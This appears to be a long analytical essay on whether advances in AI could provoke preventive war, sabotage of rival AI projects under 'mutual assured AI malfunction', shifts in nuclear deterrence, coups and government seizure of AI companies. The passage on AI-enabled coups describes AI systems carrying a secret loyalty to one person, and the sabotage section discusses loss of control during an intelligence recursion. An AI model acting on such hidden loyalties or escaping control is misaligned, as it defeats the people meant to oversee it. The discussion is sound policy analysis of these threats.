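Three surviving warheads could still destroy three cities. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a small chance that one weapon would survive might deter an attack. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, concludes that most leaders would not take that risk unless they were certain of success, and that AI could not give them that certainty.

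A state that was losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would try to restore it, and some of the quickest ways to do so are dangerous. It could build more warheads, plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or hide bombs near its rival's ports. Launching on warning makes a disarming strike harder but leaves less time to discover that the warning was false. So even a modest lead in AI could make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

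### Coercion short of nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival much better than its lesser interests. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which size and strength largely decide the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker.

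A lead in AI could therefore still bring gains where the rival would not risk nuclear war. The leader might seize a minor piece of territory or shut down a port by hacking it. Each step could be too small to justify nuclear retaliation, but together they could add up to a serious loss. Taiwan is a harder case, because several governments care about it intensely. Fearon mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island.

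In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research centre Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) doubts that such advantages would be large between advanced armed forces. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that might easily have failed, and AI could at best have identified the most promising gamble. In Ukraine, each side countered the other's drones with jammers and nets. An army that relied on AI would also lose equipment quickly, so factory output would limit how long its advantage lasted.

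Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. But he worries that a state that could disable its opponent's communications while keeping its own secure might win quickly, before the other side recovered.

If Fearon and Weisiger are right, power would shift between nuclear states, but only to a limited extent. The leader could demand more on secondary issues, and a rival would have little reason to start a ruinous war over those. But if the leader won one after another, the rival might eventually refuse to concede any more, which would risk nuclear war.

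### States without nuclear weapons

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they cannot threaten nuclear retaliation themselves. For them, a lead in AI could shift power as much as the theory requires, unless a nuclear-armed ally protects them. Fearon's example is Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Weisiger expects a widening gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't.

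Victory would not always give the winner control of the defeated country. The United States easily defeated the Afghan and Iraqi governments, but it could not impose the kind of government it wanted in either country. Weisiger suspects that AI-generated propaganda would make occupied people more suspicious and harden their resistance.

A small country has little reason to start a preventive war against the United States or China, however large their lead becomes. If its chance of winning today is 5%, AI can lower that chance by at most five percentage points, so the country gains almost nothing by fighting early. It has better reasons to look for a protector or to build nuclear weapons, though a nuclear weapons programme could itself provoke a preventive attack.

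The danger of preventive war is greater between evenly matched neighbours without nuclear weapons. If one of them expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 50% to 20% because the other is about to receive AI-guided weapons from an ally, it is in much the same position as the declining state in the dispute over the strait.

### Acting on a false fear

Fearon's case against a disarming strike would not prevent a war if governments did not believe it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the pace of AI progress matters less for deterrence than what leaders expect that progress to bring. Weisiger similarly argues that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

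Uncertainty affects the two sides differently. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would probably have doubts, which would discourage an attack. But Chinese leaders could not see those doubts or safely rely on them. For example, the Pentagon might put the chance that an attack would succeed at 20% while Beijing feared it was 60%.

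Washington would find it hard to correct the error. As with the cryptographic findings, Beijing would discount a denial made without evidence, and evidence detailed enough to convince Beijing would also show it where to hide.

Beijing might therefore respond long before such a capability existed. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions, and threaten the satellites, chips and data centres behind the other side's lead. These responses would make a crisis more dangerous even if the feared strike was never possible.

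Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers may also make the opposite error and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Mueller adds that leaders are usually reluctant to knowingly take large risks when they go to war, but that desperation has overcome this reluctance before, as it did in Japan in 1941.

Mueller advises a country that is ahead in AI not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that the American government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies and their supporters have strong reasons to make dramatic predictions that attract investment, and foreign governments also read those predictions.

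## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A government that believed the most dramatic predictions about AI might try to stop a rival before they came true. It could do so without starting a war, by covertly sabotaging the rival's work, disrupting its data centres with a cyberattack, or bombing them.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash, who study this question for the American research organisation RAND, later revised their paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It still rates the probability of war as low, but it now compares motives for "preventive attacks" rather than for preventive war, and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The change matters because a state could damage a rival's programme without either side wanting a wider war.

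*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a framework in which leaders would consider four things: what kind of power shift they expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they would face conflict or excessive demands later anyway. The bargaining model already covers the size of the shift and the cost of fighting. The effectiveness of the attack matters separately because a raid may fail. If an attack costs 15 and would prevent a loss of 40, it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 37.5%.

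Burdette and Demelash think attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to arrive quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the state that is behind has time to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since teaching officials how powerful AI could become might also give them a reason to attack.

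### Why the holder of a monopoly might attack

Burdette and Demelash's result implies that the leader in an AI race is more likely to attack, whereas in the usual story the state that is behind attacks before the leader reaches AGI. Their result still fits the theory of preventive war, because the only state with AGI is at the height of its relative power and will decline as soon as a rival catches up. Unlike most declining states, though, it would have a new technology that might let it win with few losses.

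The model of the two states sharing tolls can illustrate the difference, with the stream again worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a country without AGI would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance once its rival has AGI next period. If war costs each side 2, the shift does not force war, because the discounted fall in the country's chance of winning is 0.27, below the threshold of 0.43.

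If the rival already has AGI, it would win a war 80% of the time today but only 50% once the other country catches up next period, which is again a shift of 30 points. This shift narrowly forces war if AGI has cut the rival's own cost of war to 0.5 while the other country's is still 2 (0.27 against a threshold of 0.25), but not if both costs are 2 (0.27 against 0.40).

This argument depends on whether AGI would let its holder fight a war with little loss. If the other side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, a monopoly on AGI would not remove the main reason for restraint. The monopoly might also be brief. With Chinese models five to nine months behind, an American government would have to decide whether to attack while it was still finding out what its own AGI could do.

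### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus more on the state that is behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

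*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) would tie the threat of attack above all to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. The paper gives two reasons. A country that automated research this way might move from a small lead to superintelligence before anyone could catch up. It might also lose control of what it built, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

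The proposed response is a series of increasingly severe attacks. It starts with covert sabotage, followed by open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on AI facilities. The most severe steps include wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is supposed to show that the attacker is serious and give the other side a chance to stop.

MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to stabilise the race because a state has little reason to gamble on dominance if it expects its project to fail. The threat could also persuade states to accept inspections, which might eventually replace spying and sabotage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that a stable arrangement needs clear rules for escalation and data centres built away from cities.

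Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and point out that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not rely on retaliation. They call attacks on AI programmes pre-emptive, but most would be preventive. The comparison with Iran looks less encouraging now than when they wrote in September 2025. The strikes on Iran that year delayed a possible bomb by months, and inspectors lost access to much of the programme.

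### Where to draw the line

AI progress comes in small steps, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack if the United States advanced gradually towards superintelligence. Each step might look too minor to justify one, even if together they changed the balance of power.

David Abecassis examines the same problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. He thinks a line drawn at fully automated research would come dangerously late, because a system that writes ordinary software one month might soon be able to produce a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal.

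Moving the line earlier creates different problems. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so an earlier line could make ordinary commercial work a target. Developers also struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

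Hendrycks and Khoja reply that thousands of AI systems building the next generation by themselves would be a clear enough line. Abecassis worries that superintelligence might then be only days or weeks away, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the gap at months to years, long enough for a rival to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

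The comparison with the power grid has a weakness. China can stay well away from an uncertain line because it does not need to attack American power stations to run its economy, but AI companies have commercial reasons to move closer to automated research every year. If the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that need human help fell from 88% to 50% and later to 10%, it would be hard to say when a recursion had begun, and a rival might not know the figure.

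Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but countries would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines and think the transparency they propose would help enforce them.

### Could sabotage stop a programme?

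Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he did earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move its work elsewhere. Over time, it might also spread training across many sites or put it underground.

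Covert sabotage might not achieve much more. Abecassis notes that developers monitor model training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides lost time, but neither had to stop. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

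Hendrycks and Khoja think AI programmes are much easier to disrupt than this suggests. The most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that protected itself against all these dangers would fall behind competitors that did not.

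These arguments are compatible if AI programmes are easy to damage but hard to destroy. Sabotage would then only delay a rival, and the value of that delay would depend partly on whether the rival retaliates. If China is six months behind and sabotage delays American developers by six months, China can catch up. But if the United States retaliates and delays China by six months too, China is still six months behind.

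If both sides attacked, the leading country could even end up further ahead. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, which is roughly today's ratio. If each destroys 5 of the other's units, the United States has 65 left and China has 5, so the ratio rises from 7:1 to 13:1. A Chinese government that expected such an exchange would have a strong reason not to start one.

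Analysts also disagree about how far states should protect their data centres. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that an attack would achieve less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also favour making AI harder to disrupt. MAIM's supporters advise against hardening that rivals could see as a serious escalation, because deterrence by sabotage works only if the projects remain vulnerable. A rival could not easily tell whether a buried data centre was a sensible precaution or preparation for a bid for dominance.

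### Acting on poor intelligence

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that any government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. They feared that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", a phrase Mazarr quotes, and that misperceptions would multiply. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the difficulty of judging a rival's progress its main objection to MAIM.

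Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 5 out of 100 large AI projects are real bids, and a spy agency correctly identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless projects. It would flag about 14 projects, 9 or 10 of them harmless. A government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three.

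Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their proposals would at least reduce the uncertainty by encouraging states to talk, allow inspections and agree on what would provoke a response.

Abecassis thinks this is circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project, but without inspections it may not know which project is dangerous. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. The rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

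Refusing inspections would also be weak evidence of hostile intent, because a state might refuse them to protect itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state would show hostile intentions if it hardened its programme and rejected both transparency and negotiation, even after several warnings. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would hide its progress so that China could not tell where or when to strike. Even an American government with no plans for dominance could adopt that strategy.

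### The incentive to finish first

A state under threat of sabotage could give up its project or try to finish before the attack came. Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that stops is about as badly off as one that is sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. Mazarr adds that whoever reached superintelligence first might be able to block any attack, so the threat would no longer deter them when deterrence mattered most.

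Abecassis explains why a threat of sabotage alone may be too weak to deter a rival. Political scientists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds a penalty. If a government values success at 100 and spends 5 on a project, an 80% chance of failure still leaves the project worth 15 on average (20% of 100, less 5). The government would go ahead unless sabotage were at least 95% reliable.

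Punishment could make up the difference. In the same example, the project stops being worthwhile if the government also expects to lose at least 19 whenever sabotage succeeds. But that loss would have to come from attacks on other things the government values, which are on the upper part of the ladder, where the danger of a wider war is greatest.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined rival. They argue that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push developers towards safer ones, and that protecting a project against attack would take money and engineers that could be used to speed it up. They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance whatever the risk if it expected a strong response.

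Their argument is most convincing while a project is still years from success. Near the end, an attacker that climbs the escalation ladder slowly is less likely to attack by mistake, but it gives the developer more time to finish. Skipping the warnings leaves the developer less time but also no chance to back down. Both sides would find it harder to wait if they expected the final stage to be short.

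### Would a nuclear power take the risk?

An attack on an AI programme could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the possibility of American dominance rather than take that risk. An attack would also be hard to justify, because most governments regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as an outrage.

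Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, much as people came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think trying to dominate every other state through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses how hard it is to deter covert attacks by threatening retaliation, since the victim may not know whom to punish. That makes sabotage safer for the attacker, but it also makes an anonymous attack a poor warning, because the victim can't tell whose demands it is supposed to meet. A state that wants to use the ladder to communicate therefore has to give up some of the protection of secrecy.

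*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from winning, so racing makes a war between great powers more likely. The paper also argues that a race could lead to a loss of human control and undermine liberal democracy.

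This is a strong argument against people who favour racing because they think the winner would dominate the world. It does not establish that China would attack, because attacking a nuclear power also endangers a state's survival. A rational government would have to weigh that danger against the danger of being dominated.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Eliminating the programme might not be feasible, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The two countries leading in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But a government might still take the risk to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think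 this would be especially likely if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another faster and faster.

An example shows why the evidence matters so much. Suppose a government counts nuclear destruction as a loss of 100 and domination by a rival as a loss of 50. An attack would halve the rival's chance of dominance but carry a 20% risk of nuclear destruction.

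| Rival's chance of gaining dominance | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 32 |
| 90% | 45 | 38 |

The government waits at 60% and attacks at 90%, with the switch at about 67%. With these numbers, clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could lead a cautious government to attack, even though its values and its fear of nuclear war had not changed. If it regarded domination as a loss of only 20, it would never attack, because it would expect to lose more by attacking than it would to a rival that was certain to succeed.

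A state with little AI of its own might be more desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' work or steal their best models. Russia would still face nuclear retaliation, but it could not expect to catch up if it waited.

War could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in fighting. Such a war would have several causes, and the AI race might affect only its timing or how much each side was willing to risk.

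### What exercises and games suggest

RAND ran an exercise called Two Moonshots six times to test how American officials might reason in such a crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants acted as advisers to the American president, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

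Participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be much better at checking them. Their advice depended heavily on whether they thought getting to AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. They also more seriously considered options that could help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

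This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about a lasting first-mover advantage are among the most dangerous. The evidence is limited, since six discussions cannot establish how likely an attack is. Participants in the exercise also do not bear the consequences of their advice, and advisers to an American president can only guess how Beijing would respond.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. A much simpler game shows how such a race could settle into continual sabotage. Each side gets 10 if neither sabotages the other and 6 if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 4. In any one round, each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 although both would have preferred 10.

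If the same two states play repeatedly, they can do better. Suppose each refrains from sabotage for as long as the other does, and retaliates permanently after any attack. A state that commits sabotage then gains 2 now but loses 4 in every later round, so it makes no net gain as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This restraint requires both sides to detect sabotage, identify who is responsible, and expect the contest to continue. If one side thinks that the next breakthrough will decide everything, the threat of retaliation will do little to deter it.

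### How China's leaders may see the race

Beijing does not seem to expect such a decisive moment soon. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, experts there see the competition as gradual, which fits Beijing's emphasis on adoption. They also expect open models to bring China lasting influence abroad. American officials, meanwhile, assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small advances, so neither side may ever face one obvious last chance to attack.

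IAPS expects China to monitor American projects closely, partly because American security is probably too weak to prevent it. But IAPS also reports that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. As long as they doubt this, even accurate intelligence about an American project would give them little reason to attack it.

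Chinese leaders' doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence could also delay a response until it was more dangerous. If they were wrong, they might realise it only when an American project was close to success. They would then have much less time to negotiate, and their own developers might be unable to catch up because they had put too much effort into other approaches.

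## Does the same danger arise when people within one country gain capability in turn?

Two companies in the same country can usually take each other to court, unlike the United States and China. A company that expects AI to make a competitor much stronger next year can therefore sign a contract with it today. If the competitor would gain 20 by breaking the contract but face an 80% chance of a court making it pay 30, its expected penalty is 24, so it does better to keep the contract. Violence, such as burning down the competitor's offices, makes even less sense because the police would probably catch whoever did it.

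The same protection covers people whose own abilities improve. A worker who gets far more done with AI may win a promotion that a colleague wanted, and the colleague may resent it but has little to gain from an attack. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether people attack someone because AI, a drug or an implant is about to make that person more capable. The reassuring answer rests on theory and on how rarely ordinary competition for jobs leads to violence.

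### When the state cannot enforce a deal

The protection fails if a group controls the police and the army or grows strong enough to resist them. It can also fail against a single person who uses AGI to build a biological weapon, the danger Fearon stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Punishment comes too late to undo a mass killing, and it does not deter someone who is willing to die. A government therefore has a reason to act early against people who have done nothing yet. This is mostly a problem of private information, because the government cannot bargain with people it cannot identify.

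Commitment problems arise when organised groups compete for control of the state itself.

### The vote as a binding promise

Nobody can force a ruling elite to keep a promise to the people it rules. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote, even though they could expect this to raise their taxes. In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years, for instance during a depression or after a lost war. The elite can pay them in those years but will stop once the danger passes. Much like a declining state, the poor expect to lose power, so they may revolt while they can.

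Suppose poor households earn 10 a year, taxing the rich could add at most 5, and a revolution would leave the poor with 12 a year afterward. The discount factor is again 0.9. If dangerous years come one year in five on average, payments made only in those years raise the poor's income to the equivalent of at most 11.4 a year. That is less than 12, so they revolt. If dangerous years come every second year on average, the equivalent income can reach 12.75, and the elite can buy peace. The dividing line is one year in three. Giving the poor the vote prevents revolution in either case, because they are the majority and can set taxes that bring them 15 every year. Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the paper in 2018, but this example relies only on a comparison of incomes.

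The more often a working class can threaten revolution, the less likely it is to win the vote, because frequent threats force the elite to keep redistributing money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it became a real democracy in 1919.

Their best evidence comes from Britain. Riots preceded the reform of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park also preceded the reform of 1867, which made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for part of the increase.

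Elites may instead have extended the vote because they came to see a narrow electorate as unjust, but Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe decades before Sweden and Germany became democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote. Politicians may also have hoped that new voters would reward them. The Conservatives lost the next election after passing the 1867 reform, but they may still have hoped to win it. Evidence from only four countries cannot cleanly separate these motives.

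The model also assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back, which is true only if the new voters can defend it. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men, and a coup followed in 1851.

### Disarming an opponent slowly or by force

Powell applied the commitment problem to weak states in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (2013). In his model, a government faces an armed opposition and chooses how much to offer it and how quickly to try to disarm it. The opposition can accept the offer and grow weaker, or fight while it still has a chance of winning. A government that moves slowly enough can compensate its opponents for each loss of strength, much as the rising state could when its navy grew in six small steps.

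Whether the government is willing to wait depends on what it gains from full control, such as investment that arrives only once the country has a single army. In Powell's model, the government buys the opposition off as fast as it peacefully can if these gains are small, and fights if they are large. Suppose peaceful disarmament takes six years, while a war would disarm the opposition at once but cost the government 20 more than the payments would. If full control is worth an extra 2 a year, the delay costs 12 (ignoring discounting), so the government pays. At 5 a year, the delay costs 30, so it goes to war.

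In this case the rising side has the motive to force a resolution, because it loses a lot by waiting. A government might be similarly impatient if it expected explosive growth from AI, but only once nobody could challenge its control.

Powell's argument is mathematical, but in practice some governments do not want to disarm everyone, because armed groups may be useful to whoever is in power. In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013) found that Colombian paramilitaries tended to persist where they delivered votes to presidential candidates with similar preferences. The effect was larger where the candidate would otherwise have done worse.

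### Coups and civil wars

Rulers often have more to fear from the people who helped them take power. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, studied regimes in sub-Saharan Africa where a few leaders jointly controlled the army and the police. None could be sure the others would not use their soldiers to seize power. A ruler could reduce that danger by throwing rivals out of the government, often together with their whole ethnic group, but the excluded group might then start a civil war.

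A made-up example shows why a ruler might accept this exchange. Suppose sharing power brings a 10% risk of a coup, in which the ruler would lose everything, counted as a loss of 100. Excluding the rival cuts that risk to 1% but adds a 25% risk of a civil war, in which the ruler would lose 30 on average. The expected loss is 10 from sharing power and 8.5 from exclusion, so the ruler excludes the rival. This choice is worse for the country, because a civil war usually kills far more people than a coup.

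Roessler combined data on which ethnic groups held power with new records of who took part in coups and rebellions. He found that rulers were more likely to exclude their former co-conspirators than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after a purge, those former allies and their ethnic groups were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime. Bleck (2020) recounts in *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* that fear of the network around the Islamist leader Hassan al-Turabi split Sudan's regime.

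The figure of 16 is a ratio, so it does not show how common rebellion was; a rise from 0.5% to 8%, for example, would produce it. It also does not prove that the purges caused the rebellions, because a ruler may purge people who are already planning to rebel. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, explains that this kind of reverse causation makes it hard to tell whether sharing power keeps the peace.

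Bleck describes later work by Roessler and David Ohls, which found that when the government and its challengers are both strong, power-sharing is more likely and rebellion less likely, but the risk of a coup is higher.

Attacks on domestic opponents are much more common than preventive wars between states. According to *The Logic of Political Violence*, governments jailed or assassinated opponents in about 7% of country-years since 1950, even without a civil war. That figure covers every motive, and nobody knows how many of these governments feared that an opponent was about to become stronger.

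### Could AI help a few people seize power?

Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed many helpers, including soldiers to hold the capital and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the coup can fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do much of this work and so remove the need for human cooperation.

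A head of state could fill the army with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the state later buys. A few people with exclusive access to the best models could also use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them. Anthropic's staff briefly had exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview, but this gave them far less power than control of an army would. No one has yet carried out a coup of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe.

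Officers who saw such a coup coming would face a clear case of the preventive problem. They have bargaining power largely because a leader needs their soldiers. A leader about to replace those soldiers with obedient machines can promise to go on sharing power, but will have no reason to keep that promise afterwards. The officers might therefore act while their soldiers still matter. A leader who expects this has a reason to purge them, as in the regimes Roessler studied.

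Whether officers attempt a coup depends heavily on what they expect if they wait. Suppose a coup would succeed 30% of the time, and they value success at 100 and failure at −50 because they would go to prison. The attempt is worth −5 on average. Officers who expect only to lose their influence, which they value at 0, will wait. Officers who expect the leader to jail them anyway, which they value at −20, will attempt the coup.

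In an established democracy, officers who lose influence usually retire on a pension. Officials can take their fears to the legislature or the courts, which is much safer than a coup. These routes work only if people notice the danger in time, and buying AI systems for the army may look like routine procurement until late. The danger of a preventive coup is probably greatest in countries where a few people share control of the armed forces and no court can enforce a deal between them. But Roessler's evidence comes from African regimes without advanced AI, so applying it to the countries that lead in AI is a guess.

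### When a government turns on an AI company

In early 2026 the US government came close to commandeering an AI company's systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he might declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

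The government chose to cut the company off. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and that the company had not received due process. The judge observed that Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it.

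The theory of preventive war does not fit the dispute well. According to the court, the two sides disagreed about who decides how the armed forces use AI, and the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The government does not seem to have acted because it expected Anthropic to become too strong to control.

The case does show that the enforcer can be a party to a dispute. Courts gave Anthropic only partial protection. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the supply-chain designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). A week after the August ruling, a senior Pentagon official said the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

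*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a hypothetical seizure that would fit the theory much better. One possible trigger is that the company is 90% of the way to an especially dangerous technology, so the government takes control before the company gets there. The US constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation".

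Unlike a declining state, a company could get a court to enforce compensation, which should make it less desperate to resist. But the payment might be small. Under the structure Anthropic planned for its stock-market listing, one share would carry the right to appoint most of the board and another would carry 50.1% of the votes, but neither would have any claim on the company's value. Porcaro suggests that the government could take only those two shares, for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for. Other shareholders would sue, and a court might be sceptical of such a new method. The president might also be unable to do this without approval from Congress.

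Company leaders who expected the government to seize their company easily would have reasons to act first. They could hide how far their research had got, move people and models abroad, or rush to finish. Porcaro thinks engineers might flee after a seizure. There is no such seizure to learn from, although the US government has become more willing to own companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the government now holds shares and describes these stakes as bids for control.

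Ackerman (2026) wants the government to go further, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is too dangerous to leave in the hands of a few rich owners. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution brings calls for sweeping political control. If Davidson and colleagues are right, nationalisation would remove the danger of company executives having exclusive access to AI but increase the danger of the head of state having it.

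A government takeover of an AI developer could also alarm other governments. If Washington suddenly took over its leading developer, a commercial lead could become a military one much sooner than Beijing had expected. A takeover meant to prevent a domestic threat could then give a foreign rival a reason to attack.

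## Would releasing capability to everyone at once, or more slowly, remove the danger?

A government takeover of an AI developer would alarm rivals partly because it could turn a product that anyone can buy into one state's private advantage. The opposite policy is to publish each new capability so that no state gets it first. Companies and governments could also slow AI development, offer access in return for restraint, or release protective uses of AI before dangerous ones. Each policy affects the size of a power shift, its speed, or how well rivals can foresee it.

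### Equal access and unequal power

Releasing a new model's weights to everyone at once can still change the odds of winning a war, because states differ in how much they can do with the model. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it could run about seven times as many copies.

Suppose two states have forces of 60 and 40, and each state's chance of winning is again its share of the total. If the stronger state has seven times as many chips, and the model therefore adds 70 to its forces and 10 to its rival's, the stronger state's chance of winning rises from 60% to 72%. But perhaps copies of the model beyond the first few thousand add little, and both states can run that many. The model would then add about the same amount to each side, which would raise the weaker state's chance of winning. The case for simultaneous release therefore assumes that states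 are limited more by access to the model than by chips, factories and skilled people.

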